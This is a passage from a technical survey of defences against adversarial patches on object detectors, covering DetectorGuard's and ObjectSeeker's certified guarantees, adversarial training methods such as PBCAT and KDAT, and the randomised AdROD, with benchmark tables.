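| NAPGuard | 74.4 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| NutNet | 72.3 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| PAD | 68.4 | 83.2 | 84.6 |

SAC and Ad-YOLO hardly changed the result for the two natural-looking patches, and DIFFender made detection under GNAP six points worse than with no defence. The natural-looking patches were also weaker attacks. Without a defence, they left AP above 70, compared with 34 for AdvPatch, so the defences had less to recover. With PAD or NutNet in place, people were easier to detect under the dog pictures than under AdvPatch. An attacker who chooses a natural-looking patch is more likely to get past the defence but loses much of the hiding effect.

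The usual explanation was that the telltale fine detail in a natural-looking patch blends in with its surroundings. Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of natural-looking and noise-like patches and found little difference in fine detail. They then compared the kinds of patch using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart the statistics of two sets of images are inside a neural network and is larger for less similar sets. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, those from three noise-like attacks were 57 to 75 apart. The natural-looking patches, GNAP and DM-NAP, were at least 138 from each other, from the noise-like patches and from clean images.

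This suggests that a trained defence has learned one cluster of similar patches and fails on patches outside it. TC-EGA's patch for YOLOv2 supports this idea. It does not look natural, but it is far from the others by this measure, and it too got past NAPGuard. YOLOv2 with NAPGuard scored 47.5 against it, compared with 72.9 against T-SEA.

Training on more varied examples can improve these defences, though not equally. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on 60% of the APDE images, leaving out two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, to serve as unfamiliar patches. AP rose in all 21 combinations of defence and attack. The average gain was 15.1 points, raised considerably by SAC's improvement from 4.2 to 71.3 against AdvCloak, and the median gain was 8 points. NAPGuard improved from 71.4 to 85.7 against DM-NAP and from 52.2 to 73.2 against AdvCloak, while Ad-YOLO improved only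 from 18.3 to 22.4 against AdvCloak.

Retraining on a narrow dataset can make a defence worse. After retraining on the 60 patches of APRICOT, NAPGuard's score against AdvCloak fell from 52.2 to 43.9. Retraining can also change what a defence marks in clean scenes, so the near-zero losses in clean AP for SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard apply only to the original versions. An operator who retrains one of them has to measure its clean AP again.

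## Defences with a proof: DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker

Defences that search for patches rely on a property that patches usually have, so an attacker who knows the property can try to design a patch without it. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker instead start from a threat model, for example one square patch that covers 1% of the image and can be anywhere in it. A certification procedure then checks each object in annotated test images. If an object passes, no patch within the threat model can hide it, regardless of the patch's pattern or how much the attacker knows about the defence.

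For an object that passes certification, DetectorGuard either reports at least part of the object or raises an alert. ObjectSeeker always reports at least part of it, with the right label. The main figure for both is certified recall, the share of the test set's real objects that pass.

The procedures need the clean image and the object's true box, so an engineer can only run them in advance. A car can't use them to check whether the guarantee covers the pedestrian in front of it. *MRCert* (2026) works towards certificates for images that already contain a patch when a deployed system receives them.

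### How DetectorGuard checks the detector

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector, such as Faster R-CNN, alongside a second network that is harder for a patch to influence. The second network outputs a coarse map of where objects of any kind seem to be, rather than boxes.

Its resistance to patches comes first from small receptive fields. A position in a network's feature grid can change only if the patch falls inside its receptive field, so a patch p pixels wide can change at most

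⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

positions along each side of the grid. Here r is the width of the receptive field, s is the spacing between neighbouring positions in pixels, and the brackets mean rounding up. Xiang and Mittal use a network called BagNet-33, for which r is 33 and s is 8. A patch 32 pixels wide can then influence a block of 8 by 8 positions. In a 416 by 416 image, the grid has 48 by 48 positions, so that block is under 3% of it. ResNet-50, the ordinary network from which BagNet derives, has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, and the same patch could influence the whole grid.

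At each position, BagNet gives a score for each object class and one for "background". DetectorGuard replaces all negative scores with zero. This prevents an attacker from producing large negative "dog" scores at a few positions to cancel the evidence from the rest of the dog. The most an attacker can then do to hide the dog is remove the contribution of the positions that the patch influences.

DetectorGuard then slides a window of 8 by 8 positions over the grid, combines the scores inside each window into one score per class, and adds the result to every cell that the window covers. A cell away from the edges belongs to 64 windows. DetectorGuard takes the cell's highest total among the object classes and switches the cell on if

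highest total > T × 64

The average window score has to exceed a threshold T. Xiang and Mittal set T to 32 for PASCAL VOC, 36 for COCO and 11 for KITTI, a collection of road scenes filmed from a car.

DetectorGuard then compares this map with the detector's boxes. If a box contains any active cells, DetectorGuard treats them as explained by the box and switches them off. If a box contains none, DetectorGuard assumes that the map missed the object and keeps the box. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then looks for groups among the cells that are still active. A group needs a cell with at least 24 active cells within a distance of three cells. Only 29 cells fit within that distance, so the group has to be almost solid. If DBSCAN finds one, DetectorGuard raises an alert and returns no boxes. Otherwise it returns the detector's boxes unchanged.

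This arrangement lets DetectorGuard use a poor classifier without making the detector much worse. When Xiang and Mittal wrote the paper, the best image classifiers with proven resistance to patches lost more than 20% of their accuracy on clean images. DetectorGuard tolerates most of their mistakes. If the second network confuses a bicycle with a motorbike, the map doesn't change, because it contains no labels. If the network misses an object on a clean image, DetectorGuard still keeps the detector's box. The second network can cause a false alert only by switching on cells over empty background, and T and the clustering step remove most of those cells. The detector can also cause a false alert by missing an object that the map correctly shows.

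### Why the proof works

To get past DetectorGuard, an attacker has to stop the detector from reporting an object and also stop the object from leaving a cluster on the map, which is the part the proof addresses.

For one object and one patch position, the certification procedure takes the clean image and sets to zero every score that a patch in that position could influence. Because DetectorGuard has already removed negative scores, no patch pattern could produce lower scores. The procedure builds the map from the remaining scores and runs the clustering step on the part inside the object's true box. If a cluster remains, it would remain under every pattern in that position, because a pattern can only add active cells. The attacker can then avoid an alert only if the detector returns boxes that switch off enough of those cells, and any such box overlaps the object.

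The procedure repeats this for every patch position. A 32-pixel patch has about 148,000 possible positions in a 416 by 416 image, but many of them influence the same block of the grid, so only about 1,600 distinct cases need checking. The object passes if a cluster remains in all of them and the detector also finds the object on the clean image.

The proof does not restrict the size or label of the box that explains the cluster. A box that covers a corner of the pedestrian, a box that covers the entire image and a box labelled "sofa" would all count as successes. The corner box may be enough for a car that only needs to detect that something is ahead, but the whole-image box would be nearly useless.

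### DetectorGuard's false alerts and certified recall

These results are for Faster R-CNN and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of the image. "Close" means less than eight grid cells from the object. Xiang and Mittal measured false alerts and certified recall at a clean recall of 80% for VOC and KITTI and 60% for COCO. They calculated certified recall on 500 images from each dataset.

| | VOC | COCO | KITTI |
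|---|---|---|---|
| AP on clean images, without DetectorGuard | 90.0 | 66.7 | 89.9 |
| AP on clean images, with DetectorGuard | 89.6 | 66.5 | 89.1 |
| Clean images with a false alert | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Certified recall, patch far from the object | 25.7% | 10.7% | 31.6% |
| Certified recall, patch close to the object | 19.4% | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Certified recall, patch on the object | 8.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

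DetectorGuard lowers AP by less than one point on every dataset. Its false alerts are a more serious problem, since 1.4% of images is about 1,500 an hour for a camera that takes 30 a second. The guarantee against patches on the object covers only about one object in fifty on the road scenes. DetectorGuard may still raise an alert when many of the others are attacked, but there is no proof that it will.

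Much of the weakness comes from small objects. About 15.2% of the objects in VOC and 44.5% of those in COCO and KITTI are smaller than a 32 by 32 pixel patch, and no defence can find an object that the patch covers completely. Certified recall against close patches is about 60% for dogs, which tend to fill a large part of a VOC photograph. The test is also harsher than many real attacks, because it allows a 32-pixel patch on every object, while a sticker on a distant car shrinks in the image along with the car.

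Shrinking the patch to 8 by 8 pixels raises certified recall by only 2.0 points for close patches and 2.8 points for patches on the object. The gain is small because, given the receptive field, even a patch that small can influence a block of 5 by 5 positions.

A better detector would not help much either. Xiang and Mittal also simulated a detector that makes no mistakes on clean images. On VOC, its certified recall against far patches was 28.6%, only 2.9 points more than Faster R-CNN's, so the map limits the guarantee. The simulated detector had fewer false alerts on VOC, 0.9% against 2.9%, so most of Faster R-CNN's false alerts there probably came from objects it had missed.

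On VOC, Faster R-CNN took 80.9 milliseconds per image, the map 48.5 and the comparison 0.2. The total is about 130 milliseconds on one graphics card and 81.1 on two, because the detector and the map can then run at the same time.

### How the settings move both numbers

DetectorGuard's settings trade false alerts against certified recall, and lowering the threshold T raises both. Suppose a cell on a dog has an average window score of 50 on the clean image, and a patch in the worst position could remove 15. The remaining 35 keeps the cell on if T is 32 but not if T is 36. A cell on an empty stretch of wall that scores 34 by mistake is also on at 32, where it may contribute to a false alert, and off at 36. Xiang and Mittal chose 32 for VOC because it kept false alerts below 1% with the simulated perfect detector. With real detectors, the same setting gave 2.9% and 4.0%.

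A larger window shows the classifier more of the image, so it makes fewer mistakes on clean images. But a patch then affects more windows, which lowers certified recall. Requiring more active cells for a cluster also reduces false alerts and certified recall.

Xiang and Mittal report the same effect when they increase the distance within which DBSCAN counts neighbours, and they attribute it to clusters becoming harder to form. This is surprising, because a larger distance takes in more neighbours, which should make clusters easier to form. Anyone who adjusts this setting should check on their own images whether the false alert rate rises or falls.

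### How ObjectSeeker works

ObjectSeeker uses only an ordinary detector, which it runs many times on partly blacked-out copies of the image, because a patch can't affect the detector's output for a copy that doesn't contain it.

By default, ObjectSeeker divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced. For each line it makes two copies of the image, each with a different side blacked out, for a total of 120. Unless the patch is enormous, some lines miss it, and each of those lines gives a copy without the patch. The method doesn't depend on identifying these copies or knowing the patch's size, shape or position. If a poster hangs to the right of a pedestrian, a line between them gives a copy that contains the whole pedestrian and none of the poster. If the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, a line just above it gives a copy with the head and shoulders but not the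 patch.

ObjectSeeker pools the boxes from all the copies with the boxes from the original image. The copies need a higher confidence threshold because the detector makes more mistakes on cut-off objects. For a YOLOR detector on VOC, ObjectSeeker uses a threshold of 0.5 on the original image and 0.9 on the copies.

The same motorbike may now have dozens of boxes, some around the whole machine and others around the part that was visible. IoU is a poor test for duplicates here, because a box around exactly half of a motorbike has an IoU of only 0.5 with the full box. ObjectSeeker instead uses intersection over area (IoA), the share of one box that lies inside another:

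IoA(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / |a|

A box around half of the motorbike lies entirely inside the full box, so its IoA is 1. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a copy if more than 60% of it lies inside a box with the same label from the original image. It then groups the remaining boxes and merges each group into one box. On a clean image, few boxes besides the original ones should remain. Under a hiding attack, the original box is missing, so ObjectSeeker keeps the boxes from the copies.

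### ObjectSeeker's certificate

An attacker who knows the defence could try to exploit the discarding step. The attacker can influence what the detector reports on the original image and on any copy that still contains the patch. A patch might therefore make the detector report a false box in the original image, placed so that ObjectSeeker discards the correct box.

The certificate shows how far this can go. Let g be the object's true box and m a box that the detector finds in a copy without the patch. Let τ be the discarding limit, 0.6 by default. A false box can remove m only if it covers more than τ · |m| of m's area. At most |m \ g| of that area, the part of m outside the object, can miss the object. The false box must therefore cover more than this share of the object:

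(τ · |m| − |m \ g|) / |g|

Suppose the object covers 20,000 pixels and m covers 12,000 of them plus 1,000 pixels of background. The result is (0.6 × 13,000 − 1,000) ÷ 20,000, or 34%. If the attacker leaves m alone, ObjectSeeker reports a box covering at least the 60% of the object that m covers. If the attacker removes m, the false box covers more than 34% of the object and has the right label, because ObjectSeeker compares only boxes with the same label. Merging boxes can only increase the share covered.

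The certification procedure passes an object if, for every position of the patch, at least one copy without the patch contains a box for which this share exceeds a required minimum. The default minimum is zero, so a box covering any part of the object is enough.

### What ObjectSeeker gains and costs

*ObjectSeeker* compares the two defences on the same detectors, with a square patch covering 1% of the image. This table gives the results for Mask R-CNN built on a Swin transformer. Mask R-CNN is closely related to Faster R-CNN. ObjectSeeker's figures include the guarantee that the label is right, which DetectorGuard doesn't offer.

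| | VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean AP, no defence | 93.9 | 69.6 | 89.5 |
| Clean AP, DetectorGuard | 92.8 | 69.2 | 89.4 |
| Clean AP, ObjectSeeker | 92.6 | 68.9 | 89.4 |
| Certified recall, far patch, DetectorGuard | 31.2% | 11.4% | 23.9% |
| Certified recall, far patch, ObjectSeeker | 68.0% | 34.9% | 68.8% |
| Certified recall, patch on the object, DetectorGuard | 10.4% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
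| Certified recall, patch on the object, ObjectSeeker | 22.5% | 11.7% | 10.5% |

The two defences have almost the same clean AP, but ObjectSeeker's certified recall is two to three times DetectorGuard's for far patches and 2 to 15 times DetectorGuard's for patches on the object. *ObjectSeeker* found that certified recall against a patch anywhere in the image equals the figure for patches on the object, so an operator who can't rule out a sticker on the object should use the bottom row.

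ObjectSeeker raises no alerts, so the paper *ObjectSeeker* gives its false alert rate as zero. Its mistakes on clean images are extra boxes. For example, if the detector labels a half-hidden motorbike as a bicycle, ObjectSeeker reports that box as well as the motorbike's, because boxes with different labels don't count as duplicates. Feng and colleagues measured false alarms on 28.2% of clean images with ObjectSeeker, which makes sense if they counted extra boxes as alarms. A car might brake for an extra box, as it might for an alert.

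As with DetectorGuard, the settings move the guarantee and the clean results together:

| Change | Certified recall | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| More lines | Rises, with little gain beyond 30 | AP falls by less than 0.5 points |
| Lower confidence threshold for the copies | Rises | More wrong boxes |
| Lower discarding limit τ | Falls | AP rises |

ObjectSeeker's main disadvantage is its running time. With 30 lines in each direction, the detector has to process 121 images instead of one. If less than about 20 times the detector's normal computation is available, DetectorGuard gives the better guarantee, using about twice the normal amount. The detector can process ObjectSeeker's images in parallel. With 10 lines in each direction and images 1,280 pixels wide, eight graphics cards cut the time from 771 to 117 milliseconds. Reducing the images to 640 pixels cut it to about 40 milliseconds,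 or 25 images a second, and certified recall fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, recall fell to 41.2%. Eight graphics cards would be a lot for one camera in a car, but a company checking recorded video could manage without them.

### What the guarantees leave out

Both guarantees are weaker if the system must detect a minimum share of the object. For YOLOR on VOC, ObjectSeeker's certified recall against patches on the object is 18.0% when detecting any part is enough, but 4.35% when averaged over minimum shares from zero upwards. Against far patches, the figures are 58.9% and 34.5%. A second version of ObjectSeeker can guarantee a box with an IoU above 0.5, as in ordinary detector tests, but only against far patches. Its certified recall with YOLOR is 48.3% on VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

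ObjectSeeker's certified recall hardly changed for patches far from or close to the object as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, but it fell for patches on the object. Certificates cover patches with any pixel values, including colours that no printer can reproduce, so they somewhat underestimate robustness to printed patches.

Multiple patches are harder to defend against. To handle two, ObjectSeeker has to try pairs of masks, which takes hundreds of copies of each image. In a trial on 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches on the object. In a similar trial of DetectorGuard on 50 images, adding a second 32 by 32 patch cut certified recall from 8.7% to 3.1% for patches on the object, while recall for far patches stayed at 27.3%. Both trials checked only a small sample of the possible positions,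 so neither is a proof, and the true figures could be lower.

ObjectSeeker can make detection worse when there are more patches than it was set up for, as it did in tests by Ma and colleagues. It keeps every box from the original image, so the damage presumably came from wrong boxes it added.

The guarantees also cover only hiding attacks. Neither defence deletes a box that the detector reports on the original image, so an appearing attack that fools the detector gets past both. Xiang and Mittal suggest adding a robust classifier that checks the contents of each box and removes boxes it labels "background". This step has no proof, and a false box may stay if the patch fills most of it. Xiang and Mittal accept this because the box at least marks the patch, but a car might still brake for it. DetectorGuard's proof also puts no limit on how much evidence a patch can add to the map, so an attacker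 could provoke alerts on purpose.

### Certified and empirical defences in the same test

Zheng and colleagues compared DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker with nine empirical defences, meaning defences tested against attacks but without a proof. To suit the certified defences, they limited the number of patches per image to one, two or three, all made with the T-SEA attack. This table gives the AP for people with Faster R-CNN, for some of the defences:

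| Defence | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 41.0 | 36.5 |
| NutNet | 86.1 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| NAPGuard | 85.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| PAD | 84.7 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| LGS | 74.2 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| ObjectSeeker | 71.5 | 71.0 | – |
| DetectorGuard | 70.6 | 70.0 | – |
| SAC | 67.4 | 65.6 | 61.4 |

The best empirical defences score about 15 points higher than the certified ones. The certified defences lose less when a second patch appears, but Zheng and colleagues give no results for them with three patches. They say ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

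AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 understates what the certified defences do. If ObjectSeeker draws a box around only a pedestrian's head and shoulders, it still meets its guarantee, but the box is too small to count as correct. DetectorGuard never adds a box, so its AP can exceed the undefended detector's only if the scoring somehow converts alerts into detections. Its AP of 70.6 depends on how the scoring does this.

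The larger difference is that a test measures performance against one attack, while a certificate limits what any attack within the threat model can do. Suppose two defences are tested on 100 pedestrians with a known patch. The first finds 86 and has no proof. The second finds 71 and has a certificate covering 20. A new patch designed with knowledge of the first defence might reduce its 86 to 60 or to 5, and the test can't rule out either. The second defence could also find far fewer, but not fewer than 20 as long as the attacker stays within the threat model.

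Whether that guaranteed minimum is worth 15 points of AP depends on where the attacker can put the patch. For patches on the object, ObjectSeeker's certificates cover roughly a tenth to a quarter of objects. Most pedestrians would therefore have only unproven protection, which NutNet also provides, with better performance. If the attacker can only put up a poster some distance from the object, the certificates cover about two thirds of the objects in VOC and KITTI with Mask R-CNN, and the case for a certified defence is much stronger.

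### Certified work in 2025 and 2026

Recent certified defences against patches mostly protect image classifiers. *CertMask* (2025) describes a set of masks that provably covers every possible patch position, and the computation needed for certification grows only linearly. It leaves video and patches of unknown size for future work, though ObjectSeeker's lines already handle unknown sizes. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee similar to DetectorGuard's, in which a classifier warns of every harmful patched version of a certified image. Unlike earlier methods, it can certify images that the classifier gets wrong or labels inconsistently when parts are masked. Xiang and Mittal expected better robust classifiers to raise DetectorGuard's certified recall, but these methods may not fit directly, because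 they compare a classifier's answers on masked copies, whereas DetectorGuard needs a lower limit on the scores in each window.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) is closer to object detection because it protects classifiers that give several labels to one image. It calculates lower bounds on precision as well as recall. The precision bound limits how many false labels an attacker can add, and DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker lack this protection against appearing attacks. But PatchDEMUX does not locate the objects.

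Other researchers try to prove properties of the detector itself, without masks or a second network. According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification does not yet work for large detectors. A benchmark from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses only a reduced version of YOLOv2 on images of 52 by 52 pixels, a 64th of the area of the 416 by 416 images in the APDE tests. The task is to prove that at least one box still identifies the object after small changes to the image.

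Median smoothing, another method that *LipSSD* reviews, works on full-size detectors and gives guarantees for both box positions and labels. The guarantees hold only if the total change to the image stays within a limit, which a visible patch that completely changes the pixels it covers would usually exceed. *LipSSD* also describes the method as hard to use where delay matters.

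## Hardening the detector by training and random variation

ObjectSeeker runs one detector more than a hundred times per image to obtain its guarantee. Changing the detector itself so that a patch has less effect on it takes less computation. An engineer can train the detector on attacked images in advance, or software can vary its weights at random from frame to frame so that an attacker can never optimise a patch against the exact detector in use.

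A hardened detector usually raises no alarm, so it has no alarm threshold or false alarm rate. As with defences that edit the image, any loss of accuracy on clean images appears as lower AP, from missed objects, wrong boxes or both.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training solves one problem inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its labelled boxes, f_θ the detector with weights θ, L the detector's error, δ the change to the image, and E the average over the training images. The inner step searches for the change that increases the error most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. The two steps alternate, so each new attack targets the detector's current weights. For patches, a mask restricts δ to a small region.

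The inner step takes a lot of computation because it normally needs many passes through the network. A shortcut called FreeAT gets the gradients for both the image and the weights from a single backward pass and updates both at once. It repeats this several times on each batch of images so that the attack builds up.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images substantially. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, trained Faster R-CNN on COCO against faint noise that covered the whole image and changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 0.1 to 18.6 under attack but fell from 62.2 to 41.2 on clean images. When they started from a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) that had already gone through adversarial training on a large collection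 of classified photographs, AP reached 25.5 under attack and 49.3 on clean images, still 12.9 points below the original clean-image score.

Li, Chen and Hu also tested AARD, an earlier method that seemed to avoid this loss of accuracy on clean images. An SSD trained with AARD scored 75.4 on clean PASCAL VOC images, against 76.2 for an ordinary SSD. AARD's inventors had reported a score of 41.5 under attack. When Li, Chen and Hu ran the same attack with smaller steps, AARD scored 0.7, below the ordinary detector's 1.3. If training barely lowers a detector's accuracy on clean images, it may not have changed the detector much.

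### Patches from a generator

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2021), in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, used adversarial training to defend Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and RetinaNet against appearing attacks. They adapted the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones, by replacing the second network with the detector. The generator receives random numbers and one of COCO's 80 classes, and produces a patch meant to make the detector report an object of that class. The training program scales the patch to between 5% and 25% of the image, rotates it by up to 20 degrees and pastes it at a random position.

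The generator and the detector train in turns. The detector minimises

L(x, y) + L(x′, y)

where x is the clean image and x′ is the same image with the patch. The labels y are the same in both terms, so the detector learns to report the real objects and ignore the patch.

For Faster R-CNN with a 50-layer backbone, this training lowered clean mAP only from 41.8 to 41.4. Patches optimised on the original detector cut its mAP to 3.9, but the trained detector kept 33.1, close to the 36.4 it scored with a control patch of random noise. The protection was much weaker against patches with a different texture (mAP 9.7) and almost disappeared when Gittings and colleagues optimised new patches on the trained detector (5.6). They suggest that the generator did not produce enough different attacks.

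### PBCAT: patches combined with faint noise

Adversarial clothing is harder to defend against than a single patch because the pattern can cover most of the body. AdvTexture is a repeating pattern for fabric, and AdvCaT disguises the attack as camouflage. In *PBCAT* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN to resist both without showing it either attack.

For each labelled object, PBCAT has a 50% chance of adding a square patch near the object's centre. The exact position is random, because a patch in a fixed position would tell the detector where the edges of the box are. The side of the patch is 0.28 times the diagonal of the box, so it covers 16% of a square box. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 smaller squares, measures how strongly the pixels in each one affect the detector's error, and keeps the half with the strongest effect. Finally, it adds faint noise to the whole image.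 The total change is

δ = (δ_p ⊙ M) + δ_g

where δ_p is the patch's change, M marks the squares that PBCAT keeps and δ_g is the noise. The patch can change a pixel by up to 64 brightness levels and the noise by up to 4.

The training uses faint noise because larger patches destroyed so much of each object that the detector learned slowly and ended up less robust. The noise reaches every part of the image and leaves the objects recognisable.

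This table gives average precision (AP) for detecting people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The attackers knew each defence and optimised against it. The clothing tests used computer-generated people placed in photographs.

| Defence | Clean, INRIA-Person | AdvPatch | Clean, clothing test | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
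| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 81.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Training on noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

All the defences that search for patches failed completely against the clothing. The method of Li, Chen and Hu, which trains on noise alone, did far better, although it was not designed for patches or clothing. When PBCAT was trained with square patches but no noise, its AP was 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector's, and under 2 against both kinds of clothing. Adding noise raised these scores to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5, and selecting the most sensitive squares accounted for the rest of PBCAT's gain.

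Clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on INRIA-Person and rose by 6.1 in the clothing test, but INRIA-Person probably hides most of the damage because the people in it are easy to detect. The noise-only detector lost just 0.3 points there, while the same training method lowered Faster R-CNN's score on COCO by 12.9 points. Li, Zhu and colleagues say that PBCAT slightly lowers clean accuracy, but they give no clean result for all 80 COCO classes. That result matters for a car, which has to find distant cyclists and partly hidden signs.

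PBCAT doesn't slow the detector at run time, but training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for the noise-only method. The benefit varies between detectors. Against AdvPatch, PBCAT raised AP from 2.4 to 56.3 for the transformer DN-DETR, but only from 53.9 to 58.0 for the one-stage detector FCOS. According to its supplement, *PBCAT* left out YOLO detectors because nobody had published adversarially trained backbones for them.

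### Repeated rounds of attack and training

An attacker can make new patches for a hardened detector, and its owner can then retrain it on them. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) repeats this cycle for several rounds with YOLOv10 and patches that hide people. During training, each person had a 25% chance of carrying a patch.

Clean AP for people, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, stayed at 58 or 59 throughout. Plain grey patches lowered AP to 52 on the original detector, so any further loss comes from the pattern. When each round of training used only one new patch, fresh patches lowered AP by another 10 points on average and by up to 16. Training on three new patches per round helped, but detectors became worse at resisting patches from the round before. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set solved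 that problem, though new patches still lowered AP more than grey ones.

Bayer and colleagues also warn that if too many training objects carry a patch, the detector can learn that a patch is part of a person and report people who are not there, while too few patched objects make the training ineffective. A common compromise is to use equal numbers of clean and attacked images. *IPG* (2025) describes this approach and still found somewhat lower accuracy on clean COCO images.

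### Why KDAT improves on clean images

Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, in *KDAT* (2025), report a training method that improves detection on attacked and clean images. KDAT makes two copies of a detector, a "teacher" with fixed weights and a "student" that continues to learn. The teacher processes clean images. The student processes the same images with and without patches, and learns to match the teacher's results in both cases. The objective has four parts:

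L = α₁ L_OD + α₂ L_FM + α₃ L_CLS + α₄ L_FA

L_OD is the detector's ordinary error against the labelled boxes. L_FM compares the internal features of the student and teacher. For attacked images, the teacher's features come from a copy of the image with the patch blacked out, since the student has no information about what is behind the patch. L_CLS compares the class probabilities that the student and teacher give to the same area. L_FA depends on the type of detector, and for Faster R-CNN it compares the objectness scores of the proposals. Each part weights clean and attacked images separately. When the student does better than the teacher on a clean image, the student's own features become the target.

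Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues trained with patches from one attack, DPatch, and tested on three. These are their mAP figures at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on COCO, before and after KDAT:

| Detector | Attack | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | DPatch | 58.9 → 61.3 | 35.2 → 50.1 |
| DETR | Google's adversarial patch | 54.8 → 57.9 | 31.0 → 43.5 |
| DETR | Masked PGD | 53.4 → 55.9 | 32.7 → 43.5 |
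| Faster R-CNN | DPatch | 48.3 → 50.6 | 22.9 → 34.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Google's adversarial patch | 51.9 → 50.1 | 16.4 → 31.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Masked PGD | 49.6 → 52.0 | 22.3 → 34.3 |

KDAT does little harm on clean images because of its training method. It starts from an already trained detector, uses only 200 images and, for DETR, changes the weights in very small steps. The teacher model also keeps the student's results on clean images close to the original ones.

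An improvement is harder to explain, but it has a precedent. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) raised clean mAP on COCO by 0.3 to 1.1 points by adding mildly attacked images to the training data. They normalised these images separately from the clean ones inside the network, which kept them from distorting the clean images' statistics and made the gain possible. Their gains were smaller than most of KDAT's, although they trained on all of COCO.

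Part of KDAT's gain probably comes from the choice of test images. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues kept only attacked images that had fooled the undefended detector, and measured clean mAP on the same images without the patches. That is why the undefended DETR has three different clean scores in the table. The undefended detector is at a disadvantage on these images because they were chosen for fooling it. Some other defences also improved in this test. Ordinary adversarial training raised DETR's clean score on the second set of images from 54.8 to 57.2, and Ad-YOLO matched KDAT's 61.3 on the first.

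KDAT also didn't always improve clean results. Faster R-CNN lost 1.8 points in one row of the table and 1.3 points on Superstore, a set of photographs of shop products with printed patches. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues attribute the Superstore loss to having to train on images with blacked-out patches instead of clean images. Under attack, mAP on Superstore rose from 56.8 to 78.8.

KDAT also seems to change the detector less than PBCAT does, since an attacker who optimises against the KDAT-trained detector needs only 8 to 10% more steps. It is an easy way to improve a detector's defence against existing patches. Before using it, an operator should measure clean AP on a complete test set, including images that were not selected for attacks.

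### AdROD: ten new detectors for every frame

Adversarial training still produces one fixed detector, which an attacker can copy and study. AdROD, a defence by Wu and colleagues, generates ten different detectors for each camera frame and combines their results. It trains only on clean images, so it needs no examples of patches.

The detectors come from a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. An ordinary hypernetwork for the small YOLO model that Wu and colleagues protect would need 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector itself. AdROD keeps the original weights and generates only a small correction to them:

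Θ′ = Θ + BA

Θ is the b × a matrix of original weights in one layer. The hypernetwork turns a vector of random numbers into two thin matrices, B (b × r) and A (r × a), whose product has the same shape as Θ. With r set to 4, a 256 × 256 layer needs 2,048 generated numbers instead of 65,536. The whole hypernetwork shrinks to about 10 million parameters.

Without further pressure, the generated detectors could all turn out nearly the same. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for similarity:

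L = (average detection error) + (β / N) Σ γₙ²

Here γₙ is the average correlation between the detectors' weights in layer n, ignoring its sign, and N is the number of layers that AdROD changes. A larger β makes the detectors more varied but less accurate on clean images. Wu and colleagues set β to 1.

Varying the weights was not enough to stop the attacks, so AdROD also shuffles the image's pixels. It divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and rearranges the pixels inside each block, using a different order for each colour channel. The random vector that produced a detector's weights also sets its pixel order, so each detector learns to detect objects in images shuffled in its own way. The shuffling breaks up the fine pattern of a patch differently for each detector. Blocks of 8 by 8 would break it up more but also make real objects harder to detect.

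### Which boxes to keep

The simplest way to combine the ten detectors is to keep every box that any of them reports and then remove overlapping boxes. Wu and colleagues tested this rule against SysAdv, a patch that hides stop signs from detectors. The attack success rate is the share of frames in which the detector misses, mislabels or badly misplaces the sign. Clean mAP is measured on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

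| Version | Attack success rate | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Original YOLO | 72.8% | 56.2 |
| Original YOLO on shuffled images | 83.4% | 13.2 |
| Generated detectors, no added variety | 70.5% | 56.2 |
| Varied weights only | 61.3% | 54.4 |
| Matching pixel shuffles only | 49.8% | 47.6 |
| Both, keeping every box | 19.5% | 42.4 |
| Both, with AdROD's box selection and merging | 19.5% | 54.1 |

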